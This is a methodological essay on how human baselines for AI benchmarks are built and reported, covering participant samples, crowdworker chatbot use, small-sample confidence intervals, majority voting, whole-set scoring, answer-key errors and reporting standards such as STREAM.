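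*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which aims to measure how well a model chooses and interprets experiments in AI research, set a much higher bar for its participants. It recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, each with experience directly related to their task. Before they started, the study paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review.

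In each of the eight tasks, a person or model proposes experiments, and a separate AI system writes the code and runs them on a single processor. Each person or model gets 40 hours of computing time. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main result is a ratio called the compute multiplier. If the best researcher needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

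Comparing the best human attempt at each task with the model's average over six runs sets a demanding standard for the model. Using the best attempt also makes the baseline depend on how many people the team could afford to test. With 24 people and eight tasks, each best attempt was chosen from about three, and a fourth or fifth person might have done better. Adding more researchers would have been expensive, at an average of $9,123 per run, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

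The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, but the AI system did their programming. The baseline therefore measures expert judgement with very capable technical help. This suits Jaffe and Sherburn's question, because a researcher who programs slowly might still choose experiments well. It would not support a claim about who is better at AI research as a whole, and the benchmark does not test whether people or models can pick worthwhile problems.

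*HUME*, by El Assadi and colleagues, compares people with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. Its participants were of a third kind, all men aged 20 to 35 who worked in natural language processing, although the team had recruited for cultural and linguistic diversity. Each had native or near-native command of the language they were tested in. Two people did each English task, and one person did each task in Arabic, Russian, Danish or Norwegian.

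People averaged 77.6% across the benchmark and the best model 80.1%. The human advantage was largest outside English. The annotator who judged whether Arabic texts were positive or negative, for example, scored 95.0%, while the best model scored 77.5%. The paper plausibly suggests that native speakers understand cultural context that models miss. But each of these results depends on one man, and a different Arabic speaker might have scored 85%. The team's confidence intervals for classification account for the small number of texts he read, but not for differences among Arabic speakers.

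The narrow group could raise or lower the average. People who work with language data may be unusually good at applying labels consistently, but they may also be worse than others at recognising emotions in posts by people unlike themselves. Settling this would require a second group of annotators, which the study did not have.

### Can students stand in for everyone?

Accounting and AI research are specialised work, so it is fairly easy to identify the right people to test. *PersuasiveToM*, *FANToM* and *ToMBench* measure the ability to infer what others think and feel, which almost everyone uses every day, so the students they test have to stand in for people in general. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether students are representative, because many of their experiments use them.

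*The Weirdest People in the World?* (Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, 2010) is the best-known criticism. It cites a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. The paper calls these participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In its comparisons across societies, WEIRD groups were often at one extreme. American undergraduates, for instance, were among the people most affected by the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look different in length. San foragers in the Kalahari barely experienced it.

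If even judgments of a line's length vary this much, we have little reason to assume that people everywhere read a faux pas or a hint the same way. The *ToMBench* students were Chinese, so the "Western" part of the label does not fit them, but they were still far more educated than most people in China or elsewhere.

Students can also differ from other adults in the same country. Robert Peterson (2001), in *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research*, collected meta-analyses that reported results for both groups. Students resembled one another slightly more than the other adults did, and effects sometimes differed in size or direction between the two groups.

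James Druckman and Cindy Kam (2011) defended student samples in *Students as Experimental Participants*. Most experiments compare two conditions, such as reading one news story or another, to see whether the difference has an effect. They argued that using students is a problem only if the effect depends on a characteristic that hardly varies among students, such as age. If the story changes everyone's opinion by a similar amount, a student sample will show about the same effect as any other sample.

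A human baseline is a level of performance, and levels can differ between groups even when experimental effects do not. Finding the same effect in different groups therefore helps justify many experiments but does little to justify a baseline. Suppose that making a story more confusing lowers every reader's score by ten points. Students might drop from 95% to 85% and older adults from 80% to 70%. An experiment on confusing stories would find the same effect in either group, but a model that scores 78% on the harder version would be below the student baseline and above the older adults' baseline.

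In *Experts, Amateurs, and Refrigerators* (1986), Margaret Neale and Gregory Northcraft had students and professional negotiators make deals in a simulated market. Framing the outcomes as gains or losses influenced both groups, though the professionals still reached better deals. The students were adequate for studying the effect of framing, but their results would have been a low baseline for professional skill.

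Those who favour student negotiators cite Uta Herbst and Sandra Schwarz (2011), *How Valid Is Negotiation Research Based on Student Sample Groups?*, for the view that trained students perform like professionals. The two positions are compatible if training provides much of what professionals learn from experience. This helps the case for *PieArena*, in which models negotiate against business-school students who have taken a negotiation course. It does not help the case for the theory-of-mind benchmarks *FANToM* and *ToMBench*, whose students had no tutorial and were not selected for social skill.

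Graduate students probably score higher than the average adult would. They are practised readers and test-takers, and in the pronoun study local students scored about 12 points more than crowdworkers. If the same gap held on *ToMBench*, the average adult would have scored slightly below GPT-4 in 2023, instead of ten points above it. That is only a guess, because the pronoun task is different and some of the gap may have come from crowdworkers paying less attention. But a ten-point lead for 20 graduate students is not enough to conclude that a model is worse than people in general.

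### Inattention and AI use among crowdworkers

Crowdworkers are an alternative to graduate students and usually vary more in age and occupation, but researchers have difficulty telling whether the workers did the tasks and did them without help.

For this reason, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) did not use crowdworkers in *PhyGround*. They needed people to judge whether AI-generated videos obeyed physical laws, such as whether unsupported objects fell. They wanted everyone to use a desktop computer, complete a training module and rate only a few videos (an average of about 13). They recruited 459 people at selective universities, including 35 graduate students with training in physics, and offered course credit.

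Even so, the team excluded 107 of them, or 23.3%. Some gave every video the same score, and others gave every aspect of a video the same score. The team also checked for people who submitted ratings without playing the video or within a few seconds of opening the page, but did not exclude anyone on that evidence alone. These participants were rating videos rather than taking a test, but the same behaviour would lower a human baseline.

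The complementarity study excluded only about 1% of its crowdworkers, but this doesn't show that crowdworkers are more careful than university students. The study used different tasks and pay from *PhyGround*, and it relied on attention checks, whereas *PhyGround* compared each person's answers with other people's and recorded their behaviour. More thorough checks will find more careless participants, so a low exclusion rate is weak evidence of good data.

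A newer problem is that workers may use AI to do the task. Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted in text, and trained a classifier to recognise summaries written by a model. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarising is a task people would readily give to a chatbot, so the figure may be lower for multiple-choice questions.

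Later studies found similar rates. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) estimated language-model use at around 30% for another summarising task. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025), 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The true rate could be higher, because people may not admit to something they think is against the rules.

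Attention checks can catch people who don't read the question, but they no longer offer much protection against AI models. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Sean Westwood (2025) describes an AI agent he built to complete surveys on its own, which passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

When participants submit the tested model's answers, the measured gap between people and the model shrinks. Let *h* be the score of people working alone, *m* the model's score and *q* the share of participants who submit the model's answers. The measured human score is (1 − *q*)*h* + *qm*, so the measured gap is (1 − *q*)(*h* − *m*). If a third of participants use the model, a true gap of 15 points shrinks to 10, whether people or the model are ahead. If participants use a different model, the effect depends on how good that model is.

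MMLU's crowdworker score dates from 2020, before chatbots were common, so chatbot use is unlikely to have affected it. A team that repeated the study online today might get a much higher score even if the workers knew no more than those in 2020. Students tested at home can use a chatbot just as easily. Supervised testing in person would prevent most of this, but it costs more and brings back the bias towards people who live near a university.

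### Matching the people to the claim

The rule is to test the people named in the claim, or else to limit the claim to the people tested. Different claims need different groups:

| Claim | People to test |
|---|---|
| People can find the answers to these questions | A few capable people, who may be students |
| The model is better than most people | A representative sample of adults, with the spread of their scores |
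| The model is better than a profession at a task | People who do that task for a living, each within their specialism |
| The model would improve on an existing service | The people who provide the service now, in their usual conditions |
| The model is better than any person | The best people available, with enough time, tools and pay to do their best |

*The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a 2023 study in which raters compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with doctors' answers on Reddit. The raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins found that the doctors' replies averaged 52 words and were often curt, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. Because the doctors were answering strangers online, the study is relevant to someone deciding whether to ask Reddit or a chatbot, but it is poor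 evidence of what the same doctors would tell a patient during an appointment.

The second claim depends on what "people" means, and researchers disagree about that. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample, while *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as matching a "well-educated adult" and gives GPT-5 a score of 57% by that standard. Graduate students reasonably approximate well-educated adults, but not a representative sample. Well-educated adults would probably do better on most of these tests, so a model could match the average of a representative sample and still fall short of the well-educated adult standard.

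Researchers who can't afford a better sample can still make their claim more specific. *ToMBench*, for example, could have claimed only to compare GPT-4 with Chinese graduate students, not with humans in general.

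## How do sampling, voting and testing conditions change the human score?

Two teams can test the same kind of people on the same benchmark and report different human scores, because the score also depends on how many questions people answer, how the team combines their answers, and how much training, time and pay people get.

### An audit of SuperGLUE and SQuAD

When models first beat the "human" score on popular language tests, few readers knew how it had been measured. Declerck and colleagues went back to the original papers for SuperGLUE and SQuAD to find out. By 2023, the best models beat the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. The table shows five tasks, and its last column gives the highest score among the five leading models.

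| Task | Questions people answered | How the score was formed | Hourly pay | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 100 (3% of the test) | Majority of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 500 (17%) | Majority of five | $17.00 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 300 (21%) | Average | Not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
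| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences | 166 (all) | Majority of four | Not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD: reading with common-sense knowledge | Not given | Not given | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

The two versions of SQuAD, where the answer to a question is a phrase from the passage, also scored people differently. The first version compared one worker's phrase with the others', so someone who marked "in 1912" when the others marked "1912" would fail an exact match despite understanding the passage. The second version used the majority answer from an average of 4.8 workers per question. Models led people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The first version's harsher rule may explain part of its larger lead, but the second version also added questions with no answer, so the two leads are not directly comparable.

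Some of these conditions held people back and helped models, as Declerck and colleagues conclude, but others did not. Majority voting usually raises the human score. Screening also raised it for six of the SuperGLUE tasks, by admitting only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round. Testing people on 3% of the questions favours neither side if the team draws the questions at random, as SuperGLUE's designers did, but it makes the human score much less precise.

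According to the audit, there is no good evidence that the models of 2023 were superhuman at language, but the same flaws also prevent anyone from concluding that people were still better.

### How precise is a score from a small sample?

The usual 95% interval, two standard errors either way, works badly for small samples and high scores. For someone who gets 18 of 20 questions right, it runs from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values by pulling the estimate towards 50%, and pulling harder when the sample is small. For a share *s* of *n* questions, it is

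(*s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

In *FANToM*, the benchmark about conversations that someone missed, students answered every question correctly in 28 of 32 sets. With *s* = 0.875 and *n* = 32, the formula gives (0.875 + 0.060 ± 0.129) / 1.120, or about 72% to 95%. GPT-4's best score on whole sets, 26.6%, is too far below that range for sampling error to explain the gap. However, GPT-4 also had to answer extra questions, which may account for part of the gap.

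Kim and colleagues found that students led by 93.8% to 80.6% on the two-option belief questions, but this lead is less secure. With only 32 questions, the students' score has an interval of 80% to 98%, so the 13-point lead is barely distinguishable from no lead.

The same calculation weakens some claims that models had overtaken people. On BoolQ, workers answered 89 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval of 81% to 94%, so the best model's 92.4% could be above or below what those workers would have scored on the full test. On RTE, where people answered 500 questions, the interval is 91% to 95%, and only the best of the five models, at 96.0%, is above it.

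Adding questions shrinks the margin of error slowly. For a score near 90%, the margin is about 6 points either way with 100 questions, 3 with 400 and 1.5 with 1,600. Scoring the models on the same questions that people answered, as *RAIL* did, improves the comparison with less effort, because an unusually easy sample then raises both scores.

### Which gaps in PersuasiveToM survive?

Yu and colleagues write that their three students solved "50 dialogues in total", but do not state how many questions the students answered. The published percentages fit a smaller baseline of about 91 questions of each type from about 18 dialogues.

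The fit is not perfect. The judgement score of 97.83% matches 90 of 92 (or 45 of 46), and one of the whole-dialogue scores, 81.82%, matches 18 of 22 dialogues. The smaller count is inferred from the arithmetic, and the team's records might differ.

The next table uses 92 judgement questions and 91 of each other type. The GPT-4o scores are for direct answers. GPT-4o answered more than 2,000 questions of each type, so the margin of error on its scores is at most two points.

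| Question type | Students | 95% interval | GPT-4o | GPT-4o below the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 100.00 | 96–100 | 98.75 | No |
| Persuader's belief | 92.31 | 85–96 | 89.49 | No |
| Persuader's intention | 78.02 | 68–85 | 46.02 | Yes |
| Persuadee's desire | 84.62 | 76–91 | 50.10 | Yes |
| Persuadee's belief | 87.91 | 80–93 | 80.03 | No |
| Persuadee's intention | 94.50 | 88–98 | 88.78 | No |
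| Next strategy | 86.81 | 78–92 | 73.00 | Yes |
| Judgement of strategy | 97.83 | 92–99 | 97.55 | No |

Three of the eight gaps are larger than sampling error would explain. The 32-point gap on the persuader's intention is far larger, while the 0.28-point gap on judgement amounts to less than a third of one question. If the students did answer the questions about all 50 dialogues, the intervals would be narrower, and the gaps on the persuadee's belief and intention would also be too large to be sampling error.

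The students led GPT-4o on all eight types, but the eight comparisons are probably not independent, because they probably involve the same three students and many of the same dialogues. The students' sweep is therefore probably weaker evidence than it would be with independent comparisons, where they would have only a 1-in-256 chance of leading on all eight if people and GPT-4o were equally good.

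The uncertainty is larger than the table shows, because questions about the same dialogue are not independent either. A student who misreads Alice's mood in the second exchange will probably misread it in the third. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per dialogue and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same dialogue. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would provide as much information.

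Nobody has published the within-dialogue correlation, *ρ*, for *PersuasiveToM*. If it were 0.5, which is high, the design effect for next-strategy questions would be 2.5, because there are about four per dialogue. The 91 questions would then give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval for the human score would widen to 72%–94%, which includes GPT-4o's 73%. For the persuader's intention, with about five questions per dialogue, the interval would be 61%–89%, and GPT-4o's 46% would still be clearly below it.

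The choice of students adds further error. All these intervals describe what the same three people would have scored on more questions, not how three other students would have done. Suppose three students scored 70%, 78% and 86%. Their average is 78%, but a 95% interval for the average of all such students runs from about 58% to 98%. Asking the same three another thousand questions would hardly narrow that interval, because three people are too few to show how much students vary.

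Adding people narrows the margin of error. With 20 students and the same spread of scores, the margin would fall from 20 points to about 4. *ToMBench* has this advantage because it used 20 students.

### Majority votes

Suppose three people answer a two-choice question, and each has a probability *p* of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each person scores 80%, the group therefore scores 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%. A group of five, the number used on most SuperGLUE tasks, would score 94.2%.

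Models usually answer each question once. A model that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than every one of these annotators but would score below their vote, which was right 89.6% of the time. A reader who saw only the two published numbers would conclude that people were ahead.

The gain can be bigger when there are more options, because wrong answers are less likely to coincide. The group score in this example rises to 91.7% if there are four options, wrong answers are spread evenly among the incorrect ones, and a random pick settles cases where all three people disagree.

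In practice the gain is often smaller. People tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose everyone gets the same half of the questions right, and each person has a 60% chance on each of the others. The individual average is still 80%, but the majority of three scores only 82.4%. Voting lowers the score on questions that most people get wrong. For example, if each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

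*PersuasiveToM* compares a vote of three students with single answers from each model. On the persuader's intention, which has six options, the vote scored 78%, 32 points ahead of GPT-4o. If the students' errors were independent and all questions were equally hard, each student would have scored about 65% alone, still 19 points ahead of GPT-4o. The students probably shared some errors, so their individual average was more likely between 65% and 78%. On the persuadee's intention, where the published gap is under six points, GPT-4o may have done as well as a typical student.

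WiC's designers averaged the scores of four people, which ranged from 79% to 82%, instead of taking a majority vote. A vote would probably have scored higher, but the best model was 2.3 points behind the average, so averaging did not change who was ahead. The choice might have changed who was ahead on BoolQ, where the five workers' vote scored 89.0%. Their average, which isn't in the audit, may have been several points lower.

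The average human score is the right comparison for the claim that a model does better than a typical person. A majority vote shows what a small panel could do, and helps check whether people can find the answers at all. To compare a model with a panel, a team can ask the model the same question several times and take its majority answer. Yu and colleagues could have done this, because they ran their models at a setting that lets answers vary between runs. Voting would help the model less than it helps people if the model repeated the same mistake each time.

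### Scoring whole sets of questions

Some benchmarks give credit only for answering every question in a set correctly, which can turn a modest gap into a large one. If a person is right 90% of the time and a model 80%, and errors are independent, the person gets all the questions in a set of five right 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and the model 33% (0.8⁵).

| Questions in a set | Person (90% per question) | Model (80% per question) | Gap |
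|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 22 points |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 26 points |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 24 points |

The underlying abilities are the same in every row. A designer who wanted a larger gap could get one by grouping the questions.

In *PersuasiveToM*, the students answered every question about the persuadee's belief correctly in 55.56% of dialogues, compared with 36.19% for GPT-4o. The paper takes such results as a sign that models struggle to follow a character's changing state of mind through a whole conversation.

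Simple multiplication gives nearly the same numbers. Each dialogue has about 4.9 belief questions, and raising the single-question scores of 87.91% and 80.03% to the power of 4.9 gives 53% and 34%. The eight-point difference per question is therefore enough to explain the 19-point difference per dialogue, without assuming any special difficulty in following the whole conversation. If the students' figure is 10 out of 18 dialogues, its interval is 34% to 75%, which includes GPT-4o's score.

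In *FANToM*, the students answered all three questions correctly in 87.5% of the sets. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so in about 77%. All eight errors fell in four sets, perhaps because students lost track of who was in the room during those conversations and then got several answers wrong. This clustering is useful for understanding how people fail, and single-question scores don't show it.

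The scoring rule can change which version of a model looks better. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on the persuadee's desire by almost 19 points, but it cut the share of dialogues with every desire answer correct from 19.35% to 6.57%. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correct answers were presumably clustered, with some dialogues entirely correct and others mostly wrong. The better version therefore depends on whether someone needs a single reliable answer or a whole conversation without a mistake.

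Whole-set scoring makes sense when a single error spoils the result, or when a designer wants to catch a model that gets one format right by guessing. A paper that uses it should also report single-question scores and the number of questions in a set, so readers can work out how much of the gap comes from requiring every answer in a set to be right.

### Training, time, tools and pay

SuperGLUE's workers practised on 30 examples of each of the six tasks before the test. Practice probably helped, but screening out workers who scored below the median may have raised the human score more. If workers' scores followed a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the upper half would average 88%. The real effect would be smaller, since some people pass a short screening test by luck, but the score would still describe the better half of the workers.

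RTE's screening was much more lenient. Workers had to answer at least 13 of 20 practice questions correctly (65%). Each question had two choices, so someone who guessed on all of them would pass about 13% of the time. Readers might call both groups "trained crowdworkers", but the two procedures select very different people.

Models often get far more training than people. The leading SuperGLUE systems had been fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of the tasks. They beat people on RTE, but ChatGPT, tested without any such examples, scored 85.2%, more than eight points below people.

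In *FANToM*, fine-tuning raised Flan-T5-XL's score on the two-option belief questions from 30.5% to the level of the students, who had seen no examples. The students hardly needed examples to understand the task, but a few might have prevented some of their eight errors. Giving models and people the same instructions is a fair test of what each can do without preparation, but a poor test of the best either can do.

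Time limits work in a similar way. The first version of SQuAD advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each, and the second advised a minute per question. At the advertised hourly rates, that comes to about 6 cents a question for the first version and 17.5 cents for the second. A worker who took longer to recheck the passage would have earned less per hour.

Tools can raise human scores a lot or hardly at all. A calculator might have given the gold medallist in the MATH baseline a perfect score, but web access did not bring GPQA's non-experts anywhere near the experts. A baseline without tools is therefore most misleading when a tool would do routine work, such as arithmetic, that the benchmark is not meant to test.

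Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores. They point to ReCoRD, where workers earned $3.60 an hour and the best model led by 4.7 points. They suggest pay might also explain the poor human result on MultiRC, though those annotators' pay is unknown. Low pay could plausibly cause careless work, but the audit can't show how large the effect is because the tasks also differ in difficulty. BoolQ's workers trailed the best model by 3.4 points even at $23.75 an hour. Measuring the effect would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to different pay rates on the same questions.

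Who marks the answers can also shift a score by a few points. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 1,835 questions that GPT-4 wrote to expose its own weaknesses, such as counting letters. GPT-4 scored 44.96% when human annotators marked its answers and 47.63% when it marked them itself. On questions about the timing of events, the difference was five points. If people mark the human answers and a model marks the model's answers, a gap of that size could come from the marking alone.

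### Reporting standards

Most of these problems would be less serious if papers published each person's answers. Declerck and colleagues recommend this so that other researchers can compute the average, the vote, the best and worst individual scores, and the whole-set score. They also want papers to describe the annotators, their pay and training, and the rule for combining answers. They recommend better training and higher pay, to match the effort developers put into improving models. They also suggest asking annotators to explain their answers, which takes longer but makes careless answers less likely and ambiguous questions easier to find.

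STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological risk, turns similar advice into a checklist. It has 28 criteria, and a company's report on its model earns one point for each criterion that it satisfies and half a point if it meets only the minimum. Three of the criteria concern human baselines:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
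|---|---|---|
| The people | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the team recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the model's test |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the team motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

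*PersuasiveToM* shows how the scoring works, though it is not a company report. It gives the number of students, their field and their scores, which would earn half a point on each of the top two rows. It would earn nothing on the third because it does not state how much time the students had.

To meet the standard, a company has to include these details in its own report rather than cite another paper for them. If it has no human baseline, it has to explain why and offer another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with other models, because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while capabilities rise to dangerous levels over the whole series.

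The standard grades how well a company reports its human baseline, not how good the baseline is. A company that tested three volunteers for ten minutes could earn full credit by describing what it did. This is reasonable for a voluntary standard, since readers can at least see that the baseline is weak. McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting describes a much more demanding baseline, in which 15 specialists with PhDs have eight hours for the test and earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus for high scores.

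*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three company reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in each of the other two reports met about half.

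The reports from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its model, but it left out the human score that the other two reported. A reader of any one report therefore could not tell whether the difference between the model and the experts was larger than chance would explain.

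The three reports came out before the standard did, so the companies were not trying to follow it. All three graders had also helped write the standard. They reduced the risk of bias by discussing every judgement as a group and sending the results to the companies for comment. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so typical reporting at the time was probably worse. Reed and colleagues believe reporting has improved over the years, but these three reports can't confirm that because they all came out in one spring.

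One paper put expert scores from other papers beside Gemini's results on six tests to show what a human baseline adds. Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. But on the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one, which is easier. In the single-answer format, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

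## How do the answer key and the choice of questions shape the gap?

A human baseline measures how often people agree with the answer key. If the key is right, this equals their accuracy. But keys contain mistakes, and some questions have no single right answer, so a gap between people and models can come from the key. It can also come from how the designers chose the questions.

### What wrong answers in the key do

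If the answer key is wrong on 10 of a test's 100 questions, someone who answers every question correctly scores 90%. A less accurate model might get only 86 of the 90 correctly keyed questions right but also match 8 of the key's 10 wrong answers, if those errors follow a pattern it has learned. It would then score 94%, four points above the person.

If a share *w* of the questions have a wrong key, and a test-taker gets a share *a* of the other questions right and matches a share *r* of the wrong keys, the score is (1 − *w*)*a* + *wr*. When *w* is 10%, a person who answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that gets 95% of the correctly keyed questions right scores higher than that person if it matches more than 45% of the wrong keys.

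Nobody can learn to predict random errors in the answer key, such as a designer typing B instead of C, so these errors lower every good score and shrink the gap a little. On a four-option test with 10% random errors, a person who is always right would score 90% and a model that is right 80% of the time would score about 73%. The measured gap would be about 17 points instead of the true 20.

*HUME*, which compares people with embedding models, includes an answer key that seems to have a learnable pattern. In a Russian dataset of paired news texts, El Assadi and colleagues found pairs marked as identical in meaning although one text gave more information. For instance, one text might report that a company had announced its earnings, while the other also gave the amount and the reason for the growth. People rated such pairs as less similar, which seems right but lowered their scores. The best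 embedding model's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the key, compared with 0.59 for the human annotator. The example shows how a sensible reader can score below a model, though with one annotator and 30 pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Where people disagree with each other

*HUME* has 26 tests drawn from 16 datasets, because some datasets cover several languages. People averaged 77.6%, which ranked fourth in a field of 14, and the best embedding model averaged 80.1%. People lost to whichever model did best on each test in 22 of the 26 tests, but they beat the median model in 16.

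The models' largest leads were mostly on tests where the two human annotators disagreed with each other. The table shows six of the English tests. Agreement is Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa for labelling, a correlation for ranking, and the adjusted Rand index for grouping. The adjusted Rand index is 1 when two people form identical groups and about 0 when their groups overlap no more than they would by chance.

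| Test | Agreement between people | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping research papers from arXiv | −0.001 | 49.2 | 84.6 |
| Grouping sentences by topic | 0.15 | 54.0 | 83.3 |
| Labelling texts as positive or negative | 0.24 | 77.5 | 95.5 |
| Labelling emotions | 0.39 | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Ranking news articles by relevance | 0.85 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
| Grouping Wikipedia entries on cities | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

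El Assadi and colleagues conclude that on the low-agreement tests, models win by reproducing patterns in the labels, not by understanding the texts better.

The emotion test supports this. Annotators had to assign one of six emotions to each of 48 short social-media texts, and the two of them chose the same emotion for only 52.1%. Many of the texts express several feelings or are sarcastic. Some labels look plainly wrong, such as "joy" for a writer who feels "very cheated" while supporting the family. (The paper's text gives the best model's score as 87.1%, but that is its average over four English labelling tests. The results tables give 75.4% for emotion.)

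The team also tested nine large language models on the same texts, giving them only the instructions that people had. All nine, including GPT-5, scored between 29% and 43%, slightly below the human score. Training on the dataset's own labels helps to explain the embedding models' big lead. These models output only numbers, so the usual procedure is to train a simple classifier on labelled examples from the dataset.

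The positive-or-negative test suggests the opposite. Annotators agreed even less, but the same nine language models scored between 93% and 100% from the instructions alone. They could hardly have done that with arbitrary labels unless they had memorised the dataset. More likely, the key was mostly right and the annotators made mistakes. Low agreement therefore indicates a problem but doesn't show whether the key or the annotators are at fault. High agreement doesn't mean that people will outscore models, either. Models also scored higher than people at ranking articles by relevance, where the annotators largely agreed and El Assadi and colleagues consider the key reliable.

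The arXiv test has more than one reasonable answer. Two annotators sorted 30 papers into whatever groups they thought best, and the answer key came from the papers' categories on arXiv, a website for research papers. A paper on how competition in food chains influences the size of genes could reasonably go with evolutionary biology or with mathematical modelling. The annotators' groupings resembled each other no more than chance would predict. The scoring formula is not corrected for chance, so a random grouping of 30 papers can score well above zero, and the annotators' score of 49.2% doesn't mean that they were half right. The best model's 84.6% shows that it groups papers much as arXiv does, which is useful for organising arXiv but is weak evidence of a better grasp of the papers.

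El Assadi and colleagues want leaderboards to report human agreement beside each model's score. They would repair or drop any test with a kappa below 0.4 or a correlation below 0.6. Applied strictly, the rule would remove the positive-or-negative test, whose key is probably fine. Having a third person check the disputed items would take longer but would show which side was wrong.

*HUME* had at most two annotators per test, so its agreement figures are rough. A larger study, *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems with tests of social and moral judgement. It took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks and gave them to 117 Prolific participants, who matched the key 69.7% of the time on average. One question asked how supportive this remark is: "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The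 key labels it unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

Another question describes Jan, who searches a house because she is scared a robber could be there, and asks why she searched it. The key accepts "was afraid of criminals" and rejects "be safe". Most participants rated both as highly likely, so a model can lose a point for an answer that most people would accept.

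Participants did worst on the questions about supportiveness, where they matched the key 45% of the time. This is somewhat better than chance, because Ying and colleagues sorted the answers into three categories (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so guessing should score nearer 33%. They describe the result as below chance, which they put at 50%.

### When the same kind of people write the key and take the test

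A key can also make the human score too high when the same people set the key and supply the human baseline. Suppose three annotators label a two-option question that has no right answer, so each effectively picks at random, and the majority answer becomes the key. An outsider would match the key half the time. Each annotator would match it 75% of the time, because an annotator is in the minority only when both of the others chose the opposite answer. If the annotators repeat their earlier answers for the baseline, they would score an average of 25 points higher than an outsider on such questions.

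This might have happened with two question types in *PersuasiveToM*, where graduate students supplied the labels that guided the key and graduate students, possibly the same ones, took the test. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark about reading young children's behaviour from silent video, reports a similar overlap. Its human scores come from five expert raters who already knew the questions. They scored between 68% and 95% depending on the question type, and newcomers would probably score lower. The stated aim was partly to check that the answers can be found from the video alone, and the raters' familiarity matters less for that than for a claim about people in general.

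The simplest precaution is to have different people label the answer key and set the human baseline. For *MultivationBench* (2026), which asks what motivates characters in illustrated stories, three computer science graduate students labelled the key. They learned the categories from a researcher with a background in psychology and received feedback on their errors over the first 100 items. Three other people set the human baseline. This removes the advantage people have when they are scored against their own labels. It doesn't remove assumptions that both groups share, and it adds a new difference between the groups if only the labellers were trained in the categories.

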